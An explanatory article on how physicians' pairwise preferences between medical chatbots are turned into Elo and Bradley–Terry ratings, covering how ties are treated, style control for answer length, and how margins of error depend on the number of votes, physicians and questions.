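# Elo ratings of medical chatbots from physicians' pairwise preferences, and how reliable they are

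## What physicians are asked to compare, and why

A medical chatbot's Elo rating summarises how often physicians prefer its answers to those of other chatbots. The rating is named after Arpad Elo, who devised the system for chess players. Two chatbots answer the same medical question, a physician picks the better answer, and the result counts as a win for one chatbot and a loss for the other. Whether the ratings rank chatbots by medical competence depends on what the physicians judged.

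On MedArena, a Stanford website, clinicians ask their own questions and compare two chatbots' answers. In the worked example in *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a user types "What are the symptoms of the flu?" and two answers appear side by side, labelled Model A and Model B. One is a numbered list of symptoms, from high fever through cough and sore throat to loss of appetite. The other begins by explaining what influenza is, and its list includes a note that not everyone with flu gets a fever. The user can click one of four buttons (prefer A, prefer B, tie or prefer neither) and may add a reason in a text box.

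Pressing one of the buttons casts a vote, which records that one rater, on one question, preferred one answer, found the two equal, or liked neither. It doesn't record the rater's reasons. For example, a clinician asked the same site a harder question about how long dual antiplatelet therapy, a pair of drugs that keep clots from forming in a new stent, should last after stenting of the left coronary artery. The usual length depends on whether the stent treated a heart attack or stable disease, and on how easily the patient bleeds, but the question mentions neither. Suppose one answer gives a single duration in a crisp, well-organised paragraph, while the other gives several durations and asks about bleeding. A cardiologist with a particular patient in mind may prefer the crisp answer because it happens to fit that patient. A colleague may prefer the longer one because it is safer for other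 patients. Each vote counts as one win, and neither shows that the crisp answer could hurt somebody with a stomach ulcer.

The vote also doesn't record how strongly the physician prefers an answer, so a narrow preference counts as much as an overwhelming one. An answer can win whether both are excellent or both are bad, unless the rater presses "neither". Ties are ambiguous too, and *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) questions how arena-style rankings interpret them. A tie on the flu question might mean that the two chatbots are equally good or that the question was too easy to tell them apart.

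### Examinations and rubrics

Asking physicians simply to pick the better answer makes sense only in light of the alternatives. The older alternative is to give the chatbot an exam. MedQA, which Jin, Pan and colleagues introduced in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020), contains 12,723 English multiple-choice questions from medical board exams, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. The best method in 2020 scored 36.7%. In 2023, Singhal, Tu and colleagues reported in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* that Med-PaLM 2, a medical language model from Google, scored 86.5%.

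That rise has left little room to separate one strong model from another. How much of it reflects clinical reasoning is also unclear, since models sometimes pick the right option even when key parts of the question are missing. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) describes both problems. The multiple-choice format is a poor test of how chatbots handle open-ended questions. Stanford HAI's announcement of the platform, *MedArena* (2025), points out that clinicians seldom have a list of options when making a diagnosis. Multiple-choice questions also don't test whether a chatbot can explain a prognosis to a family or draft a discharge note. In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) still see some use for these exams as an early signal of performance, but report that the field increasingly considers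 them insufficient for testing clinical readiness.

Rubric benchmarks address part of this objection. In HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, chatbots write free-text answers, which are checked against a list of criteria. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation, and a language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether each answer meets them. Each criterion carries points, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum available.

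The result depends on how the physicians worded their criteria. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, tested this on HealthBench Professional, a later set of 525 conversations. They took criteria of the form "at least one of the following", which give full points for a single item on a list, and split each into separate criteria that divided the same points. When the same grader marked the same answers again, scores on the affected conversations fell by between 8.2 and 15.9 percentage points. When they split both "at least one of" and "all of" criteria, the order of the six models they compared stayed the same. This flaw therefore affects claims about how good a chatbot is more than claims about which of several is better.

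Other difficulties are harder to fix by editing. Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that physicians split on 22.5% of the cases that at least two of them had graded. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) criticises the reliance on a language model as judge, which it found unstable. Finally, nobody can score the answers to a clinician's new question until somebody has written the criteria.

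### Comparing instead of scoring

A paired comparison requires no answer key, criteria or common scale. A strict physician who gives every answer two out of five and a generous one who gives every answer four can still agree that A is better than B. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose the method because they saw little hope that a large and varied crowd of raters would all apply a grading rubric the same way.

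The statistical methods are much older than chatbots. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a way to rank items from judgements of two at a time, even when the judges have not compared every possible pair. Chess federations face the same problem, because they want to rank all their players in one list but most of those players never meet. Elo described his rating system for chess in the magazine *Chess Life* in 1967.

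Paired comparison was first used with language models to train them. In 2022, OpenAI used people's rankings of model answers to train InstructGPT, the direct predecessor to ChatGPT. In April 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and partner universities began collecting votes on Chatbot Arena, a free website where anyone could type any prompt and compare the answers of two anonymous models. Visitors could keep chatting until they had a favourite, or they could press "tie" or "both are bad". The site revealed the models' names only after the vote, which, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes, prevented visitors from judging a model by its reputation. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on more than 50 models, and by the spring of 2025 it had more than three million votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion*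 (2025). The site's leaderboard first used Elo scores, but the team later moved to the Bradley–Terry model, which suits statistical estimation better.

To check the crowd's votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge a random sample of the same comparisons without knowing which model had written each answer. The students looked up the facts and spent three to five minutes on each pair. The crowd agreed with the students in 73% to 83% of cases, while the students agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to ordinary users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. That is tolerable when users are comparing poems or travel plans, but an overlooked error in a drug dose could harm a patient, which is the plainest argument for restricting medical comparisons to people with medical training.

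Google had already used pairwise comparisons to evaluate Med-PaLM 2 in May 2023. Singhal and colleagues first asked physicians to rate answers one at a time, on 140 consumer health questions. The model's answers scored about the same as answers written by physicians, and the sample was too small to detect differences of the size they saw. So the team switched to pairs and increased the number of questions to 1,066. Physicians saw two answers together, in random order and without their source, and chose one or declared a tie on each of nine points, including agreement with medical consensus, omission of important information, and the likelihood and severity of possible harm. The model's answers did better than the physicians' on eight of the nine. On consensus, for example, the raters preferred them 72.9% of the time. The physicians' answers did better on avoiding inaccurate or irrelevant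 content.

The clearer result may be due to the paired format, to the number of questions, which had also grown more than sevenfold, or to both. The study cannot separate the two effects. The team also did not examine how much its raters disagreed with each other on the rankings. However, the design let physicians judge separately some qualities that later platforms combine into a single overall vote. A physician could record that an answer was better reasoned but also more likely to do harm. In a single vote, the rater has to weigh these against each other, and only the final preference is recorded.

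Platforms for clinicians adopted the Chatbot Arena format two years later. Stanford opened MedArena in early March 2025. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) describes MOOVE, a platform run from the Swiss university EPFL, where the same clinicians give blinded preferences and separate safety scores.

### Whose votes, on which questions

The result of any such comparison depends on its rater pool, the people whose votes count, and its prompt set, the questions the chatbots answer. The Med-PaLM 2 study drew its raters from a pool of 15 physicians, six in the United States, four in Britain and five in India, with specialties from family medicine to surgery. Its prompt set came from collections of questions that the public had asked about health and medicines. The result therefore describes how those physicians judged answers for lay readers, not how a hospital specialist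 would judge an answer to a specialist's question.

Chatbot Arena has a far larger pool of users, but it is still not representative. Its founders expected users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models, and 77% of the conversations were in English.

The choice of prompts can affect ratings as much as the choice of raters. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the weaker Llama 2 on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another language model as judge to keep the rater constant. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 53.3% on film recommendations. A leaderboard built from prompts like the film ones would have shown the two models as nearly equal. Similarly, almost any current chatbot can list the symptoms of flu, so a medical prompt set full of such questions would give the models similar ratings, however much they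 differed on complicated cases.

### Reliability and validity

Two terms from measurement theory help to sort out these problems. Reliability is how consistent a measurement's results would be if it were repeated, here with other votes, raters or questions. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research on a well-known case of poor reliability in medicine, the interpretation of breast biopsies. Pathologists reach a concordance of only 75.3%, and 48% for borderline cases of atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not clearly cancerous. Two pathologists may therefore diagnose the same borderline biopsy differently.

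Validity is how far a measurement reflects what people use it to judge. A blood-pressure cuff that is too small for the patient's arm tends to read high at every visit, so its readings are consistent but too high. Taking more readings with the same cuff does not help. Only a comparison with another measurement of the same blood pressure can reveal the error, and fixing it requires a different cuff.

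An Elo rating based on few votes, or on raters who disagree, may be unreliable like the biopsy readings. With many votes, the rating may be stable but still invalid, because raters are responding to something other than medical quality, possibly length. On the 140 questions of the first Med-PaLM 2 test, the median answer length was 794 characters for the model and 337.5 for physicians, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the extra length may have helped the model. If physicians simply like fuller answers, another ten thousand votes would make the rating more stable without making it a better measure of clinical quality. But a longer answer may be better because it omits less, and we cannot tell from the votes alone which explanation is right.

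Anyone relying on a physician-based rating therefore needs to know whether it is precise given the number of votes, whether the chatbots would rank in the same order with other physicians and questions, and whether higher-rated chatbots give safer answers. The first two are matters of reliability, and larger or more varied samples can improve both. Checking the third, which is a matter of validity, requires outside evidence about the answers themselves. Chiang and colleagues conceded in 2024 that their platform measured helpfulness and overlooked safety. Elhassan and colleagues go further and argue that preference is a poor proxy for safety even when the voters are clinicians.

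## How votes are turned into ratings

The Elo system gives each chatbot a numerical rating and adjusts it after each vote. The more surprising the result, the larger the adjustment. Ratings barely change when a highly rated chatbot beats a low-rated one, because that result was expected, but they change more when the low-rated one wins.

### Updating after each vote

The prediction takes the form of an expected score. For model A, with rating Ra, against model B, with rating Rb, the expected score is

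E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Two models with equal ratings have an expected score of 0.5 each. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, or odds of 10 to 1. After the vote, A's rating changes by this rule:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − E)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant that sets the size of the steps.

Suppose chatbot A, rated 1000, beats chatbot B, rated 1100, and K is 4, the value Wu and colleagues chose for MedArena. Dividing the 100-point gap by 400 gives 0.25, and 10 to the power 0.25 is 1.78, so A's expected score is 1/(1 + 1.78), or 0.36. A gains 4 × (1 − 0.36) = 2.56 points and B loses the same amount, leaving them at 1002.56 and 1097.44. If B had won, as expected from the ratings, B would have gained only 1.44 points and A would have lost the same amount.

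In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) used a K of 32, with which the same vote moves each rating by 20.5 points. A large K lets a new model reach its level quickly, but it also lets a few odd votes change the ratings sharply. A small K makes ratings more stable but slower to adjust. With K at 4, a new model that starts at 1000 and wins ten votes in a row against opponents rated 1000 is still below 1020.

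The order of the votes also affects the result, because each update starts from the ratings left by the previous votes. If models A and B both start at 1000, K is 32 and A wins the first vote, A rises to 1016 and B falls to 984. A's expected score is now 0.546, so if B wins the second vote, A loses 17.5 points, more than the 16 it gained. A ends at 998.5 and B at 1001.5, and B leads only because its one win came last. If A wins ten votes and B then wins the next ten, B finishes about 130 points ahead, or about 4 points ahead with K at 4. Real votes are more evenly mixed than that. Still, *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) describes a demonstration in which processing Chatbot Arena's votes in reverse order shifted the ratings substantially.

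This sensitivity to recent results is useful in chess, where players improve and decline, so last month's games should count for more than those of ten years ago. Chiang and colleagues pointed out in December 2023 that most chatbots don't change in this way, and that a website can analyse all its votes together. They had first tried to steady the ratings by shuffling the votes into 1,000 random orders and calculating Elo scores for each, but they then replaced the method.

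### Fitting all the votes at once

The replacement was the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each chatbot has one fixed strength, written θ, and that the probability of i beating j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θi − θj))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Elo's expected score uses the same curve with different units.

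A computer fits the strengths by maximum likelihood. For any proposed set of strengths, the formula gives the probability of each vote the raters cast. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole record, and the computer searches for the strengths that maximize it. The order of the votes no longer matters, because a product doesn't depend on the order of its factors.

To report the strengths on the Elo scale, analysts multiply each strength θ by 400/ln 10 (about 173.7) and add a base rating. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) uses a base of 1500.

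With two models, the best-fitting difference in ratings is the logarithm of wins over losses. If A wins seven votes out of ten against B, the difference is ln(7/3) = 0.847, or 147 points. With three models, one set of ratings has to fit all three pairs. Suppose physicians cast ten votes on each pair, and A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 7–3. The first two results alone would put A 294 points above C, which implies that A should win 84% of the votes between them. A actually won 70%, so the ratings can't match all three results exactly.

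At maximum likelihood, the fitted strengths predict the same number of wins for each model as it actually had. Here A has 14 wins, B has 10 and C has 6. The results are symmetrical, so B's strength is midway between the other two, with A's a distance t above it and C's the same distance below. A's predicted wins are ten times the logistic function of t (against B) plus ten times the logistic function of 2t (against C).

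- With t = 0.5, that is 6.2 + 7.3 = 13.5 wins, which is too few.
- With t = 0.6, it is 6.5 + 7.7, or 14.1 after rounding the sum, slightly too many.
- With t = 0.576, it is 6.4 + 7.6 = 14.0.

Multiplying 0.576 by 173.7 gives 100 points. If we put B at 1000, A is at 1100 and C at 900.

| Pair | Votes | Fitted gap | Predicted share of wins | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 7–3 | 100 points | 64% | 70% |
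| B against C | 7–3 | 100 points | 64% | 70% |
| A against C | 7–3 | 200 points | 76% | 70% |

The thirty votes are about nine times as probable under these strengths as they would be if the three models were equal. However, none of the predicted shares exactly matches the votes, because one number per model cannot reproduce every pair's result. The problem is worst when preferences run in a circle. If C had beaten A 7–3, each model would have ten wins and all three would get the same rating, even though every pair had a clear favourite. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) warns that forcing such preferences into a single scale can give unstable or distorted rankings.

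When no set of ratings can match every pair's results exactly, the ratings also depend on how often each pair was compared. Suppose physicians had compared A with C a hundred times instead of ten, and A had again won 70%. Those votes would dominate the fit and shrink the gap between A and C from 200 points to 155, though no pair's share of wins had changed. Chatbot Arena shows some pairs more often than others, partly to settle close contests sooner. Chiang and colleagues therefore weight each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site would show that pair, to estimate the ratings that would result if all pairs were compared equally often. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy page from April 2026, the site still reweights votes for this reason.

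The assumption of fixed strength can fail too, since companies update their hosted models without notice. When Chiang and colleagues adopted the new method, they separated the votes for two 2023 versions of GPT-4 that they had previously pooled. The March version was rated 1201 and the June version 1152, so the March version would be expected to win 57% of votes between the two. But the votes came from different months, and the team could not at first tell whether the model had become worse or the users and opponents had changed. They put the March version back on the site to collect new votes.

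With plenty of votes, Elo updates and Bradley–Terry fits usually rank models similarly. On MedArena, the two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.95. With few votes, the rankings can differ. Gârbacea and colleagues ranked models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had cast at least 25 votes, and compared each personal ranking with the overall one. The average rank correlation was 0.43 using Elo and 0.04 using Bradley–Terry. They conclude that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual taste, but noise is at least as likely an explanation. These users asked 59 different questions on average, and the analysis covered 20 models, or about six comparisons per model. Under Bradley–Terry, a model that wins all of its few votes has no finite maximum-likelihood strength, because raising its strength always makes those results more probable. Elo limits how far each vote can move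 a rating, so a few wins can't take a model far from its starting value. Kargi and Salinas prevent infinite Bradley–Terry estimates by subtracting a small penalty for extreme strengths from the likelihood.

### Why no rating means "good enough"

Only the differences between ratings have meaning. Adding 100 points to each model in the three-model example changes the ratings to 1200, 1100 and 1000, but the gaps stay the same. The predicted shares of wins therefore stay the same too, so votes cannot be used to tell which set of ratings is correct.

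Analysts set the zero point of the scale by convention. Chiang and colleagues fix one model's strength at zero before fitting, while others commonly make all the strengths add up to zero. The base added afterwards is equally arbitrary, so a model rated 1100 on a scale centred on 1000 may be better than a model rated 1500 on a scale centred on 1500.

A convention can change a model's rating even when the model hasn't changed. Suppose a leaderboard keeps its average rating at 1000, and a weak fourth model, D, joins the example 300 points below C. To restore the average, the leaderboard must add 100 points to every rating, which raises A from 1100 to 1200.

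A hospital choosing a chatbot can't treat any Elo rating as a pass mark, because the ratings only compare models with each other. A 100-point lead predicts that physicians like the raters will prefer the higher-rated model in about 64% of comparisons, but the hospital can't tell from this lead whether either model's answers are fit to use. If every model on a leaderboard became worse but the physicians' choices between them stayed the same, the ratings wouldn't change.

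### Ties and votes for neither

The original Bradley–Terry model does not allow for ties, but raters on chatbot arenas often choose them. In the three Chatbot Arena datasets that *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* examined, roughly 30% to 40% of votes were ties. How analysts handle ties can considerably change the gaps between chatbots' ratings.

A tie usually counts as half a win for each model, so its result in an Elo update is 0.5. If A, at 1000, ties with B, at 1100, A has done better than its expected 0.36 and gains 0.56 points. Chiang and colleagues also treat ties this way in the Bradley–Terry fit. So do Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *SciArena*, a site where researchers compare answers to questions about the scientific literature. *SciArena* enters every vote twice, and counts one copy of each tie as a win for the first model and the other as a win for the second.

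Dropping the ties is simpler. The rating then describes only the votes in which somebody made a choice.

A third approach is to give ties a probability of their own. In the model that Roger Davidson published in 1970, each chatbot has a positive strength π, equal to e^θ. The chances of the three outcomes are in the proportions

A wins : B wins : tie = πA : πB : ν√(πA πB)

The square root is the geometric mean of the two strengths, and ν sets how readily the raters declare ties. When ν is zero, there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

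Suppose physicians cast 100 votes, with 40 for A, 20 for B and 40 ties. Davidson's model fits these votes exactly with πA = 2, πB = 1 and ν = √2, because these values give wins for A, wins for B and ties in the ratio 2 : 1 : 2.

| Treatment of the 40 ties | What the rating rests on | A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win each | 60 against 40 | 70 points |
| Dropped | 40 against 20 | 120 points |
| Davidson's model | 40, 20 and 40 ties | 120 points |

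The same votes give a lead of either 70 or 120 points, depending on how ties are handled, and neither figure is wrong. The lower one comes from counting ties as evidence that the chatbots are close, while the higher one describes only the votes in which raters chose a winner. Gaps from two leaderboards are therefore comparable only if both handled ties in the same way. Davidson's model and dropping ties give the same lead here because there are only two chatbots. With more, the results can differ, since Davidson's model also uses the share of ties in each pair to estimate how close the two chatbots are.

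That use of ties assumes that they are most common between equally good models. Rao and Kupper made a similar assumption in 1967, when they proposed that raters declare a tie if the difference they perceive falls below some threshold, according to *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026).

The assumption that a tie means two models are about equally good looks doubtful on chatbot arenas. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* examined 106,000 votes and found that ties were almost as frequent between models far apart in the ratings as between close ones. Ties were less likely only in the tenth of votes with the widest rating gaps, by 4% to 11%. The question mattered more. In a sample of 3,000 votes, where GPT-4.1 rated each question for difficulty and subjectivity, ties were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely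 on the most objective ones. When the rating systems ignored ties, their ratings predicted later votes, including ties, slightly better, with an average relative improvement of 3.0% for Elo and 1.1% for Bradley–Terry.

Those gains are small, and the voters were members of the general public. But if physicians behave the same way, counting ties as half-wins is one way easy questions bring the models' ratings closer together.

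The "neither" button raises a more serious problem. A physician may press it after finding both answers excellent or both dangerous, and if the analyst counts "neither" as a tie, the two votes enter the calculation as the same number. In the example above, the 40 ties could all have been "both good" or all "both bad". In either case, A's lead would be 70 points under the half-win rule and 120 if the analyst dropped the ties. Changing how these votes are treated cannot fix this on its own, because the ratings describe only how the models compare with each other, and two bad answers carry no more information about that than two good ones.

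The raw votes still contain this information. On SciArena, 1,746 of 20,832 votes were ties and another 587 were "both bad". To find out what went wrong, Zhao and colleagues read 100 cases drawn from the "both bad" votes and from votes where a leading model lost to a weaker one. The failures included claims that conflicted with the cited papers and answers that missed the question. A medical platform could publish each model's share of "neither" votes beside its rating.

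Analysts can also treat ties differently from cases where the rater cannot decide. In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026), two researchers compared summaries of patients' hospital stays. A preference scored +1 or −1, a judgement of "equivalent" scored 0, and a vote was excluded if the rater found the evidence insufficient to decide.

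The formula can take a tie as 0.5, and it can take other fractions too. An analyst might enter "slightly better" as 0.7 and "much better" as 1 to keep some of the strength of preference that a plain vote loses. Kargi and Salinas tried something similar with language models as judges, converting the difference between a judge's scores into a probability instead of a win or a loss. With plain wins and losses, the ratings differed from those based on human votes by an average of 27.5 to 63.4 points, depending on the judge. Using probabilities reduced the average difference to 17.9 points.

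### Style control

If raters like long answers, a wordy chatbot will collect wins that the basic model can only attribute to its strength. Style control adds the length to the formula, so that the votes can show how much of the credit belongs there:

P(A beats B) = logistic function of (θA − θB + γz)

Here z measures how much longer A's answer was than B's on that question, and γ is the effect of length, which the computer estimates along with the strengths. The method relies on the length difference varying between questions. A's estimated strength rises if A keeps winning even when its answer is shorter, while γ rises if A wins only when its answer is longer. If one chatbot always writes far more than the others, its strength is hard to separate from the effect of length.

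LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, measures the difference in length between two answers as a fraction of their combined length. Twenty extra tokens (word fragments) therefore count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS also included the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. After normalising all four measures, it found a coefficient of 0.249 for length and between 0.019 and 0.031 for each of the others. One normalised unit of extra length is equivalent to 43 rating points, enough to give the longer of two otherwise equal answers 56% of the votes. With all four measures in the model, GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth place to eleventh, and Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth.

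Analysts can add any feature they can measure. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. Zhao and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to check whether the citations in SciArena's answers supported the text. The coefficient was 0.155 for supporting citations and −0.154 for irrelevant or contradictory ones, so the researchers who voted on SciArena responded to the quality of the references. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the published code behind Chatbot Arena's leaderboards, includes both the basic fit and the version with extra terms.

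Style control can distort ratings when style is correlated with quality. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that longer answers may also be better. Where they are, style control attributes some of their quality to length and removes it from the chatbot's rating. A style-controlled rating estimates how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and layout, which is useful but isn't necessarily closer to clinical quality. LMSYS suggested randomised trials to measure the effect of length itself.

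### Win differences

Some studies skip the rating model and report each chatbot's win difference. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, define it as (wins − losses)/N, where N is the number of the chatbot's comparisons, including ties. It runs from −100% to 100%, and zero means as many wins as losses.

It converts easily into points. If D is the win difference between two models as a fraction, and each tie counts as half a win, the first model's score is (1 + D)/2 and its lead is

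400 × log10((1 + D)/(1 − D))

Between closely matched models, each percentage point of difference in win rates adds about 3.5 rating points to the leader's advantage. In Feng and colleagues' study, physicians judging accuracy preferred OpenEvidence, a clinical AI tool, to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 in 14.7%. The remaining 40.3% were ties. OpenEvidence's win rate was therefore 30.3 percentage points higher. Counting each tie as half a win gives it a score of 65.2%, which corresponds to a lead of 109 rating points. Excluding ties increases the lead to 194 points.

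Ties affect ratings less when raters choose them less often. In *HEART* (2026), which compared human and chatbot replies to people in distress, raters preferred the chatbot's reply in 46.8% of cases and the human's in 35.8%, with 17.4% ties. The chatbot therefore leads by 38 Elo points if each tie counts as half a win for both sides, and by 47 if ties are dropped.

The win difference is easier to understand than a rating and doesn't assume a particular curve linking wins to rating points, but it depends directly on which models are compared. Feng and colleagues' main figures average each model's results against all the others, so adding a very weak model would raise every other model's win difference. A Bradley–Terry fit accounts for the strength of the opponents, provided that one number per model describes the preferences well enough. Converting an average win difference into rating points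 gives only a rough estimate of a model's lead over the others, because the curve linking wins to points isn't a straight line.

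## How precise a rating is

If chatbot A beats chatbot B in seven of ten votes, its estimated lead is 147 Elo points, but another ten votes might split 5–5 or 9–1. Even if physicians had no preference between the two, ten votes would split 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. A rating therefore needs a margin of error, whose size depends on how many votes there are and who cast them.

### Votes on a single pair

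The standard error is the typical size of the error that comes from the luck of the draw. If a share p of all physicians prefers A, the share in a sample of n decisive votes has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The lead in rating points is 173.7 × ln(p/(1 − p)), and a small change in p changes the lead by 173.7/(p(1 − p)) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

standard error of the lead = 173.7 / √(n p(1 − p))

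For two closely matched models, p is about one half, so the standard error is 347/√n points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 681/√n. A margin of 25 points therefore needs (681/25)², or about 740, votes on that pair.

| Decisive votes on the pair | Standard error | 95% margin | Share of votes that a lead of this size predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 points | ±215 points | 78% |
| 100 | 35 points | ±68 points | 60% |
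| 740 | 13 points | ±25 points | 54% |
| 4,640 | 5 points | ±10 points | 51% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many votes. For the 7–3 result, the formula gives a standard error of 120 points, so the 95% interval runs from B leading by 88 points to A leading by 382.

These counts exclude ties. If 40% of votes are ties, physicians must cast about 1,240 votes to produce 740 decisive ones. Counting each tie as half a win for each chatbot narrows the margin of error but shrinks the lead by the same factor, so the evidence that A is ahead is no stronger. The counts apply only to preferences. Measuring how often a chatbot gives a rare harmful answer requires a separate calculation.

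### What votes on other pairs add

If physicians have compared A with C n times and B with C n times, but have never compared A with B, then A's estimated lead over B is the difference between their estimated leads over C, and the errors in those two leads combine. The standard error is 347 × √(2/n), the same as for n/2 direct votes. Physicians cast 2n votes to reach that precision, so each indirect vote is worth a quarter of a direct one.

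Indirect votes are still useful, because each vote helps to place a model relative to every rival. On a leaderboard of 12 closely matched chatbots with equal numbers of votes on all 66 pairs, about 8,100 votes give every pair a margin of 25 points. Reaching that margin with direct votes alone would take nearly 49,000.

A vote between unequal models adds less information than a vote between close rivals. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) measures the information about a model by adding up p(1 − p) over all its votes, where p is the model's predicted chance of winning. A vote between equals contributes 0.25. A vote between models 400 points apart contributes 0.083, a third as much, because the stronger model was already very likely to win. For this reason, Chiang and colleagues programmed Chatbot Arena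 to favour the pairs whose next vote would narrow the intervals most. In January 2024 the site had about 8,000 votes per model on average. If all had been independent votes between close rivals, the margin of error on the gap between two models would have been about 11 points.

Physicians' votes on chatbots A and B against a third chatbot, C, also help estimate their preference between A and B, so fewer direct votes are needed. This relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption that one number per model is enough to describe preferences between every pair. If the preference between A and B doesn't follow from how each fares against C, the indirect votes still make the estimate more precise, but they move it away from the true preference.

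### Resampling votes, physicians and questions

When there are many chatbots with uneven numbers of votes, analysts often find the margin by bootstrapping. They draw votes at random from the record, putting each one back before the next draw, until they have a new set as large as the original. They then refit the ratings, repeat the process perhaps 1,000 times, and take the middle 95% of each chatbot's ratings as its interval. Chiang and colleagues compared this with a "sandwich" formula, which estimates the spread from how far individual votes depart from the rating model's predictions. They chose the formula because its intervals were narrower in large samples.

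In their basic forms, both methods treat every vote as independent. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that this assumption often fails because the same person may vote on many prompts. Suppose five physicians each cast 20 votes on A against B, and A wins 18, 16, 14, 6 and 6. A has 60 of the 100 votes and leads by 70 points. If the votes are treated as independent, the standard error is 35 points and the 95% interval runs from 1 to 140, just above zero. But three physicians prefer A and two prefer B. The standard error calculated from the five physicians' shares is about 90 points, which is too large to tell which chatbot physicians in general prefer.

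The remedy is to resample physicians. The computer draws physicians at random and keeps all of each one's votes, so the votes of a physician with strong tastes enter or leave the sample together. In *CoArena*, which describes their company's arena for computer-using AI agents, Kovuru and Jannu (2026) group votes by judge in this way when they calculate intervals, and publish no interval when there are too few judges. With only five physicians, even the figure of 90 points is rough.

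A standard formula predicts that grouping votes by physician multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of votes per physician and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how much more alike one physician's votes are than votes from different physicians. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies the same formula to test questions grouped by subject. If 37 physicians cast 20 votes each and ρ is 0.1, the variance is multiplied by 2.9. The 740 votes then give the same precision as about 255 independent votes, and the margin grows from 25 points to 43. Recruiting more physicians would then improve precision much more than asking the same ones for more votes.

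Questions create the same difficulty. If 20 physicians all judge the same 50 questions, a chatbot can lose 20 votes over one glaring error. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research proposals written by language models, has 1,200 comparisons drawn from 200 sets of background literature. Resampling the 200 sets gave intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling the comparisons, though the order of the four models stayed the same in all 10,000 repetitions. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) tested models repeatedly on the same programming problems and found a larger effect. Intervals that allowed for the choice of problems were about twice as wide as those that pooled all the runs, and 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard could not be told apart.

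How wide the interval should be depends on the claim. In the programming study, the pooled intervals were about twice as wide as necessary for a claim limited to the problems in the study. A hospital that wants to know how chatbots will do on its own patients' questions needs the wider intervals. When the same physicians judge the same questions, the analyst can draw physicians and questions separately and keep only the votes for which both the physician and the question were drawn. On a site where physicians ask their own questions, drawing a physician also draws that physician's questions.

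Resampling can't reveal an error that affects all the comparisons. Kargi and Salinas cite an example from Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses language models as judges. Gemini 2.5 had a win rate of 79.0% with one judge and 49.1% with another, while the stated margins of error were only 2 and 2.5 percentage points.

### Why exact ranks mean little

Suppose five chatbots have ratings of 1040, 1030, 1020, 1010 and 1000, each with a margin of 25 points. Their intervals all overlap, since the top model's reaches down to 1015 and the bottom model's reaches up to 1025. Under Chiang and colleagues' ranking rule, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. All five therefore share first place, whereas sorting by rating alone would rank them from first to fifth.

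Treating two chatbots as tied whenever their intervals overlap is cautious, because the votes can be enough to separate them even then. It is better to calculate an interval for the gap between their ratings. If each rating has a margin of 25 points and the errors are independent, the margin on the gap is 25 × √2, or about 35 points. The 40-point gap between first and last is larger than that, so an analyst who had planned only that comparison could conclude that the first model was ahead. However, 12 chatbots form 66 pairs, and if all were equally good, 95% tests would still show a difference in about three pairs, so a claim about the whole ranking needs wider intervals than a claim about one pair.

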